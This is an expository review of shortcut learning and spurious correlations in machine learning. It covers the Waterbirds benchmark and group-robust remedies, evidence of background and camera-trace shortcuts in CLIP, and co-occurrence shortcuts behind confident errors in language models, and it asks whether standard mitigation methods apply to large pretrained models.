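# Why shortcut mitigation methods built for labelled datasets do not carry over to large pretrained models

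## Shortcuts, groups and the assumptions of the standard remedies

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it predicts the right answer in the training data, even though it doesn't predict the answer where people later use the model. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of neural networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays. A token identifies the hospital but shows nothing about the patient's lungs, so a network that depends on it can do well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and badly on scans from elsewhere.

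Researchers have worked on this problem under several names. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcut learning, group robustness and simplicity bias. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) adds Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was following his questioners' facial expressions. The paper also criticises researchers for rarely comparing remedies developed under different names.

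Most of these remedies assume a labelled dataset, a fixed classification task and a model that users can retrain. Large models pretrained on web data often meet none of these assumptions. Whether a remedy still works on these models depends on what it requires, and those requirements are easiest to see on the small benchmark where researchers first tried most of the remedies.

### The Waterbirds benchmark

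In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds cut from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl) or a landbird (any other species). Each background shows water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

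The bird's appearance is the core feature because it determines the right answer. The background is a spurious attribute, and its statistical link with the label in the training set is a spurious correlation. This correlation is in the data, but a shortcut exists only once a trained model uses the background to decide. Two models trained on the same skewed data can differ in how much they rely on the background.

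Which features are core depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that someone using the same images to classify birds by habitat would consider the background relevant and the plumage spurious. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those that arise in sampling, as when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of one class. Waterbirds imitates a correlation of the first kind, which even careful, representative sampling would not remove.

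A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Sagawa and colleagues state the training total and the size of the smallest group. The full breakdown appears in *Mind the GAP* (2024), and Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, give the same training and validation counts. (Kirichenko and colleagues print the four training sizes against the wrong groups, which would make waterbirds on water the largest.)

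Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is on one example, it looks for

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Grouping the terms of the sum gives $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$, where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $L_g$ is its average loss. Landbirds on land have a weight of 73%, and waterbirds on land 1.2%. Steinmann and colleagues note that the model receives images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird, so it can use any feature that lowers the loss. ERM tends to rely on the background if it is easier to learn than the bird or less noisy.

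Average accuracy has the same weighting and therefore the same blind spot. Take a rule that ignores the bird and calls everything on water a waterbird. On data with the training set's proportions it gets 4,555 of 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, and it misclassifies every waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy, the minimum of the four group accuracies, is 0% for this rule. Sagawa and colleagues trained real networks with ERM under three settings, and their results belong next to it:

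| Classifier | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| ERM, much stronger penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| ERM, stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Background-only rule (calculated) | 95.0% | 0% |

Across the three networks, the average score drops by 3.5 points, while the worst-group score drops by more than 53. The background-only rule has a higher average than the third network. A developer who looked only at the first column would have little reason to worry about any of the networks.

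The averages are comparable because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background-only rule would score 50% on a plain average over its images. They do not say which group scored the 60.0%. It was probably waterbirds on land, which had the large gap between training and test accuracy in their later experiments. A network that classified 60% of that group correctly and made no other errors would lose less than half a point on the average.

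Kirichenko and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of skew and trained the same kind of network on each to see how far the correlation in the data drives the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when backgrounds were split evenly, 73.8% when the usual 95% of training images had the matching background, and 38.4% when all of them did. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% rather than 73.8% from nominally the same training on nearly the same data, which shows how much the ERM baseline varies with the settings. Small differences between remedies on this benchmark therefore deserve some suspicion. Some of the labels are also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version with corrected labels.

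Researchers developed three kinds of remedy around benchmarks like this. Reweighting makes examples from rare groups, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, count for more in training. Group-robust training minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and its standard example is Group DRO, by Sagawa and colleagues. Retraining takes a model that already has the shortcut and trains all or part of it again, usually on data where the correlation is weak or absent. All three can raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by a wide margin.

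### How foundation models learn

A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then used by many people for many tasks. It goes through up to three stages. The first, pretraining, is long and expensive and uses text or images gathered mostly from the web. The second, fine-tuning, is a much shorter round of training on a smaller dataset that adapts the model to a task or a style of behaviour. In the third, people use the model without further training by giving it an instruction (a prompt) or a list of candidate answers. The model can learn a shortcut in either of the first two stages, and the shortcut becomes visible in the third.

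CLIP, a family of models that relate images to text, is the closest relative of the Waterbirds classifiers. It consists of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the other does the same for a text. The training data are hundreds of millions of images with the captions that accompanied them online. At each step the training procedure takes a batch of $N$ image–caption pairs and computes image embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and text embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_N$, all scaled to length one. It then adjusts both networks to lower

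$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term is small when image $i$ lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second is small when caption $i$ lies closer to its own image than to the other images. The number $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss penalises mismatched pairs that lie almost as close together as the correct pair.

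After this training, CLIP can classify images without being trained on the specific task, which is called zero-shot classification. For Waterbirds, a user writes one description per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", computes both text embeddings, and assigns each image to the class whose description has the closest embedding. No Waterbirds images were used in training. If CLIP still classifies a duck in a bamboo forest as a landbird, the cause lies in the pretraining data, where photographs of ducks and words for ducks presumably appear together with lakes. Those data have no separate labels for bird type or background, and a caption may mention both or neither.

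Language models learn by predicting text. The training procedure splits a document into tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$ (words or pieces of words) and lowers

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

the model's total surprise at each next token given the ones before it. Developers then fine-tune the result on example conversations and on judgements of which of two answers is better. Users prompt the finished model for whatever they need, be it a translation, a diagnosis or a poem. The label in pretraining is simply the next token, and it changes meaning from one position to the next. A word like "never" can be an accidental cue when the model judges whether two sentences contradict each other, and the very thing that matters when it summarises a contract.

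### The claim and what it takes for granted

In the outlook of their December 2024 survey, Steinmann and colleagues write that the standard remedies, dataset- and training-focused techniques, are "not directly applicable to large-scale pre-trained models". The claim appears in a paragraph about generative models such as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Stable Diffusion. They cite no study for it and give no reason beyond the models' massive web-scraped datasets, which probably contain shortcuts.

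The same survey is more careful earlier on. For models that undergo general pretraining and then fine-tuning, it says only that how to mitigate shortcuts effectively remains unclear, and it mentions conflicting findings on whether the robustness gained in pretraining lasts through fine-tuning. It also notes that many training-level methods can run in a separate fine-tuning phase, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket verdict.

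The claim is too strong if taken literally. Group DRO has worked on pretrained models since its first paper, in which Sagawa and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and BERT, an early pretrained language model. Those models were small by present standards, though, and the shortcut that Group DRO removed was one they would otherwise have learned from a few thousand labelled images. The claim becomes interesting when the shortcut comes from pretraining itself, or when nobody trains the model for the task.

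Steinmann and colleagues sort remedies by whether they act on the dataset, on the model during training, or at the moment of use. Their claim covers the first two and leaves the third open. It applies to data filtering, which leaves examples out before training, but not to many forms of post-hoc correction, which changes a finished model or its inputs.

The claim that standard remedies do not carry over matters only if large pretrained models have shortcuts like those seen with Waterbirds, and the next section covers the evidence for that. The claim also requires at least one of five premises to fail. No remedy depends on all five, so the failure of one premise rules out some remedies but not others.

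1. Groups can be named. Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example comes with its group, which means that somebody knew beforehand that backgrounds were the problem. Later methods drop the group labels from the training set, but Kirichenko and colleagues observe that the methods they review still use a validation set rich in minority examples for tuning, and the 2026 method of Jo and colleagues still needs a validation set with group labels. Sagawa and colleagues themselves warn that their balanced validation set is more convenient than what a practitioner would normally have. Grouping gets awkward even within labelled benchmarks. In CivilComments, a collection of 269,038 training comments for detecting toxic language, the usual evaluation uses 16 groups built from eight identities, and one comment can belong to several of them. For a web-scale corpus the list of attributes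 has no natural end. The section on groups tests this premise.

2. Weighting changes what the model learns. Reweighting and Group DRO both work by shifting emphasis among the losses of different examples, and the shift achieves little once those losses have vanished. Under standard settings the networks of Sagawa and colleagues classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and still failed on that kind of image in the test set or on its mirror image, landbirds on water. Large pretraining runs usually pass over most of their data only a few times and end with a loss well above zero, so this premise might hold better for them than for the benchmark. The sections on reweighting and on group-robust training take it up.

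3. Training can be repeated. On Waterbirds this costs next to nothing: Jo and colleagues ran all their experiments, on four datasets, on a single consumer graphics card. Researchers in this field routinely train a model many times over to choose settings by worst-group accuracy, and some methods train a first model only to find the examples on which a second should concentrate. Nobody treats the pretraining of a frontier model that way. Fine-tuning is another matter, and refitting only the final layer of a large image classifier took Kirichenko and colleagues minutes on one GPU. The answer may well differ from stage to stage, which is how the section on retraining approaches it.

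4. Data and weights are accessible. Reweighting, group-robust training and filtering need the training examples, while retraining needs the weights and some suitable data, which can be new. A company that pretrains a model has all of this. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights and often no access to the pretraining data, and someone who reaches a model through a paid interface has neither. Whether a remedy is available thus depends on who wants to apply it. The section on data filtering tests the half of the premise that concerns data, and the section on post-hoc correction looks at what remains possible for people with partial access or none.

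5. The task is classification. The definition of a group uses a label from a short, fixed list, and worst-group accuracy is a minimum over finitely many groups. According to Steinmann and colleagues, the existing datasets for studying shortcuts consist predominantly of pictures, and the vast majority pose classification tasks; summarising, ranking and open-ended generation are among the tasks they want to see covered. The tools for finding shortcuts have the same limit, since earlier detection methods, as *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes, search for subsets of data on which a model does badly at a defined classification task. Zero-shot CLIP sits somewhere in between: its users do classify, but they choose the classes after training has ended, when it is too late to weight anything by them. The section on groups tests this premise together with the first, because without a fixed task it is hard to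 say which features are spurious at all.

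## Shortcuts found in models pretrained on web data

Because zero-shot CLIP has no training set for the task, researchers infer shortcuts from the model's behaviour. They keep the class fixed, change a feature that shouldn't matter, and compare accuracies. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Both drops are consistent with the model partly classifying the background.

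A performance gap between groups is good evidence of a shortcut only if the groups differ in the spurious feature and little else. Waterbirds nearly meets this condition because the same kinds of cut-out bird appear on both backgrounds. Groups of natural photographs or animal subclasses differ in many other ways, and much of the disagreement about CLIP is over whether those differences explain the gap.

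Language models that answer open questions have no fixed classes to compare. Such a model relies on a shortcut when it bases its answer on a cue that usually accompanies that answer in the training text but does not determine it. The cue can be a word that co-occurs with the answer, such as a Russian-sounding surname that leads the model to give a Russian birthplace. It can also be the wording of the question, if its form suggests its subject.

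### Zero-shot gaps between groups

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, ran eleven pretrained models on nine benchmarks with group labels. Seven were CLIP models, two were CLOOB models (a close relative of CLIP) and two were small GPT-Neo language models. For each dataset they tried several prompts and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so a badly chosen prompt is an unlikely explanation for the gaps. Their detailed results cover four of the benchmarks and two CLIP models, one built on a ResNet-50 and one on a larger network called ViT-L/14:

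| Benchmark | What separates the groups | ResNet-50: average / worst group / gap | ViT-L/14: average / worst group / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 92.2 / 36.6 / 55.6 | 87.3 / 25.7 / 61.6 |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | Recorded gender | 81.9 / 74.0 / 7.9 | 71.9 / 62.1 / 9.8 |
| Living-17 (broad animal classes) | Subclass, such as gibbon or gorilla | 86.7 / 6.0 / 80.7 | 86.6 / 4.0 / 82.6 |
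| CIFAR-10.02 (everyday objects) | Source dataset | 69.9 / 39.1 / 30.8 | 93.2 / 72.0 / 21.2 |

The paper highlights a gap of up to 80.7 points. Its introduction attributes this gap to CelebA, but the results report it for Living-17, where the larger model has an even wider gap. Living-17 has no spurious attribute. Its groups are different animals under one broad label, and CLIP may fail on one of them because the word "ape" fits a gorilla better than a gibbon. The gap is a real weakness, but it is not strong evidence of shortcuts.

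The main evidence of shortcuts is the 55.6-point gap on Waterbirds. The gap is under ten points on CelebA, which also has a spurious attribute. Zhang and Ré saw no noticeable gap on two of the nine benchmarks, one of satellite images and one of Amazon reviews.

Zhang and Ré report Waterbirds results for seven image models, and the highest worst-group accuracy among them is 47.0%. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from ordinary training on the skewed Waterbirds training set, so the seven models did worse on their weakest group even though they had not been trained on that set. CLIP's embeddings contain enough information to classify the worst group better, because a small network trained on the frozen embeddings raised worst-group accuracy above 80% (the section on retraining covers this remedy).

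The size of the gap is less certain. *Perceptual Grouping* reports a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, far higher than that of any of these seven models. That evaluation used fine-grained bird categories, so different class descriptions probably account for much of the difference. Because zero-shot accuracy depends on both the model and the class descriptions, a single figure for "CLIP on Waterbirds" doesn't mean much.

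### CounterAnimal: a test with real photographs

CLIP might fail on pasted birds partly because they look odd. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead used real photographs to build a test called CounterAnimal. They took the latest 300 to 800 pictures of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the 400 million image–caption pairs of LAION-400M. The model had to assign each photograph one of the 1,000 class names from ImageNet, the standard labelled image collection.

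The dataset includes only the 45 animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background form the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background form the "hard" group, giving 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs in total. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

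Across all 45 animals, the model used to select the photographs was 30.2 points less accurate on the worst backgrounds than on the best. This exaggerates its weakness because the test was built from its own failures, so part of the difference is due to chance and would disappear on new photographs. Other models give a fairer estimate, and they also lost accuracy. OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture lost 23.5 points, and every other CLIP model in the comparison lost between 9 and 24.

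Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on ImageNet lose less accuracy. With a ViT-B/16 network, the ImageNet classifier dropped 10.0 points and the CLIP models between 14.4 and 20.9. They conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these spurious features, which is true of these photographs but hard to generalise. The test was designed to expose CLIP's weaknesses, and the ImageNet classifiers had labelled training examples of the same classes. Wang, Lin and colleagues themselves criticise earlier tests, on which CLIP looked very robust, because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. *From What to How* (2025) still finds CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, though worse with ambiguous class names ("crane" the bird or the machine) and with writing inside the picture. It is fair to conclude that the two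 kinds of model have different shortcuts.

The test also included MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which combine CLIP's image network with a language model. These two were tested with 20 candidate names rather than 1,000. Accuracy started low and fell further, by 8.3 points from 48% for MiniGPT-4 and by 10.0 points from 40% for LLaVA-1.5. The paper compares them with CLIP models supposedly tested on the same 20 names, but the CLIP figures are identical to those for 1,000 names, so it is unclear whether adding a language model reduced the drop.

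Why would training on captions produce a background shortcut? Wang, Lin and colleagues answer with a theorem about a linear version of CLIP. Each image and caption come from two numbers. The core feature is centred on the label $y=\pm1$ and has variance $\sigma_c^2$. The background is centred on $\mu a$, where $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, and has variance $\sigma_s^2$. On images whose background disagrees with the label, the error rate is at least

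$$1-\Phi(\kappa)-o(1),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma_c^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_s^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The theorem assumes that $p$ is close to 1, that the background is less noisy than the core feature, and that $\mu\ge(\sigma_c^2+2)/2$, meaning that the background takes up much of the image. The numerator is then at most about zero, so the model gets at least about half of the mismatched images wrong.

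Real backgrounds are seldom this dominant, and real networks aren't linear, so the theorem shows only that matching images with captions doesn't by itself protect a model from shortcuts. In an experiment that supports this, CLIP was fine-tuned on objects with coloured backgrounds, where each class appeared on its own colour in 80% of images. CLIP's training objective gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background colour.

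### How much the background explains

A model may score lower on the hard photographs for reasons other than the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to find out which parts of each image the model had used. CLIP's image network cuts a picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. Their method groups similar patches, blocks one group at a time, and measures how far the match between the image and the predicted class name falls. A separate segmentation model marks the object and the background. If the groups that mattered most lie mainly in the background, they classify the error as background-driven.

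On CounterAnimal, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. These errors therefore explain about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the groups. In most of the other errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The CounterAnimal paper also notes that flamingos' poses differ between the easy and hard photographs.

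This probably understates the shortcut. Suppose a model can barely tell two species of bear apart and usually relies on snow to decide between them. When the bear is on grass, the model uses the bear itself and picks the wrong species, so the method attributes the error to the object. The missing snow caused the error, but a map of what the model used can't show something that wasn't in the picture.

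If the easy photographs benefit from a helpful background, removing the background from both groups should close the gap. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested something close to this by isolating the object before CLIP classified it. For some strong models the gap hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on the filtered dataset DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, another filtered dataset. For these models, much of the CounterAnimal gap must come from other differences between the photographs, such as pose, size or occlusion.

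Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a benchmark in which they control the background. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. This gave 33,000 images, and eleven further versions of each, with changes of scale, viewpoint, orientation and framing, brought the total to 396,000. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original pictures. Accuracy barely changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing may have damaged some of the objects, so the change of background may not explain the whole drop.

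The method attributed 15.6% of this model's errors to the background, against 6.7% on CounterAnimal. This share roughly doubled again when the object was small. Across all 18 CLIP variants studied, including the SigLIP family, it ranged from 14.0% to 36.0% on the new backgrounds and from 28.4% to 50.7% with shrunken objects. Models rely more on the background when the object takes up less of the image. The background shortcut in CLIP is therefore real and widespread, but it usually causes a minority of the mistakes, and the raw drops on CounterAnimal overstate its effect.

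### Traces of the camera

Digital photographs carry traces, invisible to people, of how they were taken and processed, including the camera model, the exposure and the strength of the JPEG compression. Earlier work had shown that these traces affect the predictions of pretrained image networks. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found the source of this sensitivity in the training data. In Re-LAION-2B, a web-scale collection of images and captions, about 40 million pictures still have their camera settings attached. Pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. The settings therefore predict the subject to some extent, even though they don't determine it.

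To measure the effect on predictions, the researchers classify a test image by its nearest neighbours among labelled examples. In one run, the examples of the correct class have the same JPEG settings as the test image and all other examples have different ones. In the other run, the examples of the correct class have different settings and all others have the same settings as the test image. A network that ignores compression scores the same in both runs, so the difference in scores shows how much compression affects a network's predictions. The researchers test the effect of cameras in a similar way, using photographs of the same subject taken with different devices.

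The researchers then varied how strongly image processing correlated with class, and the networks' sensitivity to processing changed with it. In one experiment, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings, assigning one setting to each class and using it for a chosen share of that class's images. When the correlation was stronger, compression interfered more with the predictions of ResNet-50 networks trained on these images. Strong correlation also made the networks worse at recognising ordinary images. The networks also became better at detecting traces the researchers had not manipulated, such as those left by resizing and by the make of the camera.

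The other experiment used networks trained from scratch with CLIP's objective on three subsets of 6.4 million images from Re-LAION-2B. The association between camera settings and topics in these subsets was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Camera differences interfered most with recognition in the network trained on the subset with the strongest association, and tended to interfere least in the one trained on the subset with the weakest. A plain test of whether the networks could identify the camera settings gave less clear results.

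These experiments are better evidence of cause than any of the CounterAnimal results, because the researchers changed the correlation and kept the rest of the training as similar as they could. Their networks were smaller than released CLIP models, but the released models they tested, including CLIP and SigLIP, were also sensitive. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, was less sensitive. This fits the explanation, since DINOv2 is not trained to predict a subject.

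### Co-occurrence and wording in language models

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied a shortcut that makes language models confidently state falsehoods. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained small GPT-2-like models on short texts about half of them. A person's surname determines an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute is random, so a higher $\rho$ means a stronger spurious correlation. The training texts don't contain the answers to questions about people outside the training data, so the model should respond that the answer is unknown.

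At $\rho=0$ some detectors of made-up answers worked well, including measures of the model's uncertainty about its next words, a score based on its attention (how it distributes weight over the preceding text), and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states). At $\rho=0.9$ most of them failed to keep a reasonable precision. The uncertainty measures rely on the model being uncertain when it guesses, but a guess from the surname fits the training data about nine times in ten, so the model's uncertainty should be low. The same failure appeared when an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, was trained further on the invented people.

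Models were also trained to reply "I don't know" when asked about people who were absent from their training data. As the correlation grew stronger, the models gave this reply less often and recalled less about the people who did appear in the data.

For finished models nobody can set $\rho$, so the authors used Wikipedia as a substitute. They put questions from the factual benchmark SimpleQA to each model ten times and took the most common answer. If $Q$ is the set of articles that mention the entities in the question and $A$ the set that mention the entities in the answer, the strength of the association is

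$$J=\frac{|Q\cap A|}{|Q\cup A|}.$$

The experiments covered GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. As $J$ rose, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B also allowed tests of the detectors that need access to the model itself. All of these detectors got worse as $J$ rose, and most were barely better than chance on the fifth of questions with the strongest associations. The probe results don't cover GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3, which were available only through an interface, although the abstract mentions GPT-5 alongside the failure of internal probes.

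$J$ is a rough substitute for $\rho$, since names also appear together because the answer is true, and people write more about well-known facts. Some of the rise in confidence could therefore come from questions on which high confidence was justified. The decline in the detectors' performance is harder to explain this way, because detectors are meant to separate right answers from wrong ones. The causal evidence comes from the experiments with invented people, and the results from real models are consistent with it.

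Models can also learn shortcuts from how sentences are worded. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) concerns spurious correlations between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area. If most geography questions in the training text share one structure, a model could treat that structure as a sign of geography whatever the words mean. A test has to separate structure from meaning, for instance by keeping the structure and replacing the words with nonsense, or by keeping the meaning and changing the structure.

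### Whether scale removes shortcuts

One objection is that bigger models will lose these shortcuts without any special remedy. Wang, Lin and colleagues found some support for this, since larger CLIP networks had smaller accuracy drops on CounterAnimal. *From What to How* likewise finds that larger variants better distinguish true members of a class from images that merely contain a spurious feature.

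Three studies happened to test the same OpenAI models, which makes it possible to compare their measures directly:

| OpenAI model | CounterAnimal: easy / hard / drop | Waterbirds: worst group | COVAR, new backgrounds: accuracy | COVAR: share of errors due to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 69.1 / 45.6 / 23.5 | 47.0 | 47.9 | 14.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.1 / 56.6 / 16.5 | 34.0 | 52.2 | 15.6 |
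| ViT-L/14 | 85.4 / 70.3 / 15.1 | 25.7 | 56.5 | 17.1 |

The first two networks are about the same size, but ViT-B/16 cuts the image into smaller patches. ViT-L/14 is much larger. Going down the table, accuracy rises and the CounterAnimal drop shrinks, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls and the background's share of the errors rises slightly. Multiplying that share by the error rate gives the proportion of all COVAR images misclassified because of the background, which is 7.3%, 7.5% and 7.4%. By this measure, the larger model makes fewer errors of other kinds but about as many due to the background. The Waterbirds results deserve less weight because they can depend heavily on the choice of descriptions.

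The CounterAnimal drop partly reflects general accuracy, because a model that makes few errors has less room for a large difference between easy and hard photographs. Among the networks trained on the two billion pairs of LAION-2B, the drop falls from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG, the largest. But the small network makes 1.75 times as many errors on the hard photographs as on the easy ones, and the large network makes 1.85 times as many. Wang, Lin and colleagues report that their conclusions still hold under a different correction, which compares each model's hard-group accuracy with the accuracy predicted from its easy-group result. Large models do get more of the hard photographs right, but whether they rely less on the background depends on the measure used.

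Increasing the number of training pairs fivefold, from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, reduced the CounterAnimal drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Even that may overstate the benefit of more data, because the photographs were selected using a model trained on LAION-400M. Models trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs had smaller drops than those trained on LAION's two billion. These results don't conflict with the finding on model size, because a larger network can learn finer details of the animals from the same pictures, whereas more pictures from the same web contain the same link between polar bears and snow. In the theorem, more data only shrinks the $o(1)$ term and makes the bound firmer. Heavily filtered datasets did better, and the section on data filtering examines why.

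Older work on ImageNet classifiers shows that the effect of a larger dataset can depend on the shortcut. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of the collection, made classifiers less vulnerable to visible spurious features, although fine-tuning undid part of the gain. But Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to camera and compression traces than those trained on the smaller version. The association between JPEG settings and classes is also stronger in the larger collection, at 0.067 against 0.047. The training recipes differed slightly, but the result is consistent with a model's shortcuts following the correlations in its data. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) also supports this explanation, as the classes with large spurious gaps tended to be the same across pairs of very different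 models, with an average correlation of 0.69.

There is little direct evidence on how scale affects shortcuts in language models. Wang, Dong and colleagues saw no benefit from size between 100 million and one billion parameters, as strong correlations damaged recall and refusal in all their models. They also prove, for a simplified class of learners, that those that generalise well will pick up the correlation, while one that only memorises its examples avoids it but barely generalises. However, a billion parameters is very small for a language model, and the four real models in the study differ in more than size. The confidence pattern was still present in GPT-5, from 2025, the newest commercial model they tested.

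## Groups: deciding what is spurious without a fixed task

Pretrained models do have shortcuts, and making the models larger doesn't reliably remove them. Most of the standard remedies begin by sorting examples into groups, which leads to a short argument against using them in pretraining:

1. Reweighting, group-robust training and last-layer retraining need examples sorted into groups.
2. A group combines a target label with a value of a named spurious attribute.
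3. Pretraining on web data has no target label of this kind and no list of spurious attributes.

If all three premises hold, nobody can apply the standard form of these remedies to pretraining. The definition of a group is hard to dispute, since recent methods keep it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that acts on a model's embeddings as well as on the loss of the worst group, but it still defines every group as a pair of label and named domain. The other two premises are weaker, because some methods train without group labels, others replace groups with edited images, and models can now supply many of the labels that web data lack, although the missing attributes are easier to supply than the missing target.

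### One background, two tasks

Suppose a model learns from a web image of a duck on a marsh, captioned "mallard at the edge of the marsh". The marsh is spurious for a birdwatcher who uses the model to name birds, because mallards also appear in other places, such as car parks. But a conservation officer might use the same model to find pictures of wetlands. The marsh is then the core feature and the duck is spurious, because a model that infers wetlands from ducks will miss a marsh without ducks and return a duck in a bamboo forest.

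In the Waterbirds training set, a rule that guesses the background from the bird alone is right 95.0% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that guesses the bird from the background alone, and both rules fail on the same two groups.

Real models are not so even-handed. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, put both questions about Waterbirds to CLIP without any training on the task. When the question was the type of bird, average accuracy was 92.0% and worst-group accuracy 59.4%. When the question was the background, the figures were 96.3% and 90.6%. The birdwatcher has a shortcut problem and the conservation officer barely has one, though they use the same embeddings. (Zhang and Ré's worst-group figure for a CLIP model of this size was 25.7%, so the choice of prompt again matters a great deal.)

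Setlur and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of contrastive pretraining in which some captions name the bird and others name the background. If birds and backgrounds nearly always match, "waterbird" and "water" go with almost the same images, so the best text network gives the two descriptions the same embedding. If the bird is also the noisier of the two features, the image network puts more weight on the background. They prove that zero-shot classification of the bird is then worse than guessing on the worst group, even with unlimited data, while classification of the background has a small error on every group. The proof covers only linear networks, but it fits the CLIP results.

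Whether a remedy helps both users depends on how it works. Giving all four Waterbirds groups equal weight makes bird and background independent, which helps both users because swapping the target and the attribute leaves the groups unchanged. (The same is true of CelebA, where Setlur and colleagues, perhaps by mistake, reverse the usual task by describing gender as the target and hair colour as the spurious attribute.) Teaching the model to give the same output whatever the background, by contrast, would help the birdwatcher but make the model useless to the conservation officer.

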